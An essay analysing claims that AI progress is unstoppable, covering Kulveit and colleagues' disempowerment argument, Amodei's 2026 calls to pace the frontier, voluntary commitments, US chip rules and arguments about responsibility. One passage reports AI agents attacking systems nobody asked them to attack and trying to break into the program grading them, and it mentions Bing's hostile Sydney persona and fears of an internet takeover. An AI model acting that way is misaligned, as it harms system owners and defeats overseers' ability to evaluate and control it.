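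Kulveit and colleagues think people can still act together to influence AI development, for instance by taxing AI revenue or requiring human oversight of critical decisions, though they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. They expect such rules to work poorly unless many countries adopt them, because countries that restrained AI could lose ground to those that didn't. Their distinctive claim is that this joint control may shrink over time, so it matters when people act. If voters wait too long, their votes, strikes and purchases may no longer affect anybody powerful.

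### Do the evolutionary terms add anything?

Most of this argument holds without its evolutionary terms. When Kulveit and colleagues write in their conclusion that the risk could come from "the natural evolution of current trends", they mean only that the trends continue. The claim that firms which resist AI will lose out to those that don't is a hypothesis about selection. An economist could test it by checking whether AI spreads because firms adopt it or because firms without it close. But wages and tax revenue would fall either way.

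The evolutionary terms explain more in Kulveit and colleagues' chapter on culture. They treat ideas and practices as variants that spread at different rates, and observe that until now all of them have needed human hosts. An ideology that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear when those communities failed. If AI systems could also sustain and spread an ideology, it could outlast the people it harmed. This claim about selection implies a definite counterfactual, that the same ideology would die out if only people could spread it.

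Their example of a variant that AI can carry is weaker. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody and hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, another company's model, would behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that Sydney spread partly because AI models reproduce it easily. It may instead have spread because people found it alarming and kept writing about it. Or Llama may have picked up the behaviour from older stories about hostile computers. Researchers could test this by training one model with the Sydney conversations and one without. If both fell into the behaviour equally easily, the Sydney conversations would not be needed to explain it.

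### Amodei changes his mind about slowing down

Amodei's position changed during 2026. By the middle of the year, Amodei wanted rules like those for aircraft, under which outside experts would test the most powerful models and the government could block a release (*Policy on the AI Exponential*). In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

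He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to break into the program that graded their work. He feared that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet.

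These are reasons to want a slowdown, but in January Amodei had argued that one was impractical. Rival companies, authoritarian states and the money to be made were all still there in September. The danger could still make a slowdown more practical, because a rival's response depends on what it fears. In the scooter game, two firms can both go slow without a fine if neither expects to gain by rushing while the other waits. An AI company may see its position that way if it expects a rushed model to cause a disaster. If so, what looked like a force in January was partly a set of beliefs about risk, which bad news could change. Amodei may also have been too pessimistic in January, or may be too optimistic now.

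In the September essay he also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. He had asked what researchers would do with the extra time, since the models of that period were too weak to teach them much about the dangers. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A person can accept his argument that a pause would have been useless and still believe that companies could have paused.

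In November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Only "infeasible" is a claim about forces beyond anyone's control. He thinks a pause is undesirable because of AI's benefits, because authoritarian states might get ahead, and because he believes people can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. By his account, then, the company could stop, and it continues because its leaders think that is the better choice, but they can't stop everyone else on their own.

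His plan reflects this difference. Anthropic committed to the first step, giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The second step requires companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. The third requires an understanding with China and other authoritarian states.

Amodei also thinks one company can change its rivals' behavior through what he calls a "race to the top". He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He says that after a few recruits have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a single company has more influence than he allowed in January. But he is not a neutral source, and companies might have adopted the same practices because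 of a new law or a scandal. Someone could check by comparing when companies adopted the practices with when they lost recruits.

### Promises and measured changes of pace

In 2026, people responded to the pace of AI mostly with requests and promises. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A company gives up little by supporting a slowdown until it has to slow down, and in September Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly supported Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development, as 龙玥 reported in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, an article on a Chinese financial news site.

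The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes it as a set of voluntary commitments in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These measures may make their models safer, but a company could satisfy its auditors and still develop AI as fast as before.

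Anthropic has already begun working with outside evaluators. In a television interview that 龙玥 describes, Amodei suggested that evaluators could say how fast a pace they can keep up with, which might help set a limit on the speed of AI development. Evaluators would then affect the pace directly only if companies had to wait for them.

The legislation that Amodei outlined in November is still a proposal. It would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Suppose a company would otherwise produce such a model every six months. A 90-day delay would stretch each cycle to about nine months, so the company would produce four models in three years instead of six. The effect would be smaller if its staff could use the delay to prepare the next model without the new one's help.

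Measurements so far show no slowdown. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into a single index. In its September 2026 figures, the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the record from 169 to 174, ahead of the earlier trend. Anthropic released the model only two months after Amodei's first call and had probably begun work on it earlier, so this isn't strong evidence that pacing has failed. But without a measured slowdown, we can't yet credit the calls with any effect.

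One measure already has the force of law. On 19 November the United States began to require licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Chinese companies had been able to rent chips in data centres abroad without importing them. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

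That is only a forecast, but if it is right, one government can slow a leading Chinese developer considerably without anybody's agreement, and without controlling everything that drives progress. Suppose companies use four times as much computing power each year, and better methods make each unit three times as effective, for a combined twelvefold gain each year. If governments froze the amount of computing power but not the methods, the yearly gain would be threefold, and AI would take a little over 11 years to make the progress it would otherwise have made in five. The delay could be longer, because researchers need computing power to find better methods, or shorter if AI helped them find methods faster.

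The chip rule is meant to slow China, so it may not affect the pace in the United States. But it will help test the common claim by American companies and officials that they can't slow down because of China. If the rule widens the American lead and companies use the extra time for safety work, as Amodei hoped in 2025, then rivalry with China was probably an important reason they hadn't slowed down before. If the lead grows and they go just as fast, the reason is domestic, perhaps their rivalry with one another or their investors' expectations.

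### Who decides?

Ben Rhodes, who advised President Obama on foreign policy, thinks that talk of unstoppable AI lets powerful people avoid responsibility. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Rhodes (2026) writes that the heads of AI companies say only the government can slow them down, while the government says the market will determine the pace. Both say they couldn't stop even if they wanted to, because of China, but Rhodes calls this powerlessness an illusion.

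Each excuse could be partly true, since none of these people can set the pace of AI alone. But the government can change what the companies are allowed to do, and the companies can stop lobbying against such changes.

The historian Leo Marx made a more general objection in "Technology: The Emergence of a Hazardous Concept" (2010). Its final paragraph, which Schneider quotes in *Technology as “an all-purpose agent of change”*, includes the sentence "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." Marx thought people had come to treat "technology" as the name of a thing with its own power over history. This, he wrote, relieves citizens of difficult decisions and makes them feel politically helpless.

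Marx's sentence is too strong if it means that inventions have no effects. A cheaper chip changes what a company can afford to do, even if somebody still has to decide to do it. But his warning applies to sentences that leave out everyone who decides. Schneider advises his students to avoid the word "technology" wherever they can and name the particular thing they mean. We can do the same with Amodei's 2025 phrase "forces too powerful to stop", which might become "investors expect large profits, companies fear losing customers to each other, and the American and Chinese governments fear each other's armies". This version is longer, but readers can check it and see whom to approach.

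People who call for a slowdown can also hide who benefits. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it become cover for entrenching American AI companies. For example, a rule might require tests that Anthropic could easily afford but that would ruin a small competitor. That would be a reason to examine the rule closely, but it wouldn't affect whether the danger is real.

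### Claims that help to make themselves true

Saying that nobody can stop AI may help make it true. It could make companies rush, as it could with the scooter makers. Legislators who think a law would be useless also won't spend months drafting one, and engineers who dislike a project may join it anyway if they believe someone else would build it without them.

Drago thinks recruitment explains much of Mechanize's interest in inevitability. Its essay ends with a job ad for software engineers that begins "Want to help accelerate the inevitable?" He argues that the field has so few top researchers that they are hard to replace, even with money, and mentions one who turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta.

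Suppose a start-up needs 100 engineers to automate a certain job. Sixty would join gladly. Another 200 would prefer that nobody automated the job, but would take the salary if they thought someone would automate it anyway. If an essay persuades them that this will happen, the start-up can fill its posts and automate the job. Otherwise, it is 40 engineers short. But if 150 engineers would have joined gladly, the essay makes no difference. So we can't tell whether a claim of inevitability is self-fulfilling without knowing how many people would help anyway.

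The claim that full automation is inevitable can also defeat itself, if it frightens voters into demanding a ban. Researchers could get some evidence by randomly assigning people articles, only some of which call full automation inevitable, and then asking whether they would work on it or support a law against it. Survey answers may differ from what people do when offered a job, so tracking which articles led people to apply would be better still.

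Drago also thinks it inconsistent to recruit people for something inevitable, since it would happen without them. Barnett and colleagues say that people can hasten automation even if they can't prevent it, which would explain the recruiting. But if their engineers can bring automation forward, other people may be able to delay it, and whoever brings it forward is partly responsible for how little time everyone else has to prepare. keller makes this point against them and says that they shouldn't pretend to be "innocent agents of gravity".

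In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the belief that AI will inevitably destroy humanity false and self-fulfilling. He didn't apply the same caution when he claimed in that essay that nobody could substantially slow AI. If company heads and officials believed him, they had less reason to try to slow it.

### Why the pressure still needs a name

Competition also makes it hard for companies to slow down. Kulveit and colleagues quote a remark from research on competition between states: "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". "Mandatory" is an exaggeration, but a company that waits while its rivals don't may lose its customers, investors and best researchers. Its managers may then have little influence over what happens next. Dafoe's account of military and economic competition explains why people so often make a choice they would rather nobody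 made.

Rhodes largely agrees about the remedy, although he calls the powerlessness an illusion. He wants the government to require safety tests, and if it won't, he wants the companies to agree on a pause or a significant slowdown. Both proposals would bind several competitors at once. He would hardly need them if he thought each company could slow down without putting itself at a disadvantage.

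Suppose a campaigner believes that only greed keeps Anthropic from slowing down. She may spend a year shaming the company until it agrees to wait six months. If OpenAI and Google carry on, they may take its customers, and the most capable AI may arrive only slightly later than it would have. If she had taken the competition seriously, she might have spent the year campaigning for a law that made all three companies wait and gave inspectors the power to check. She would still have to find out how quickly Chinese companies could catch up, because legislators would ask about it and an American law would not bind those companies.
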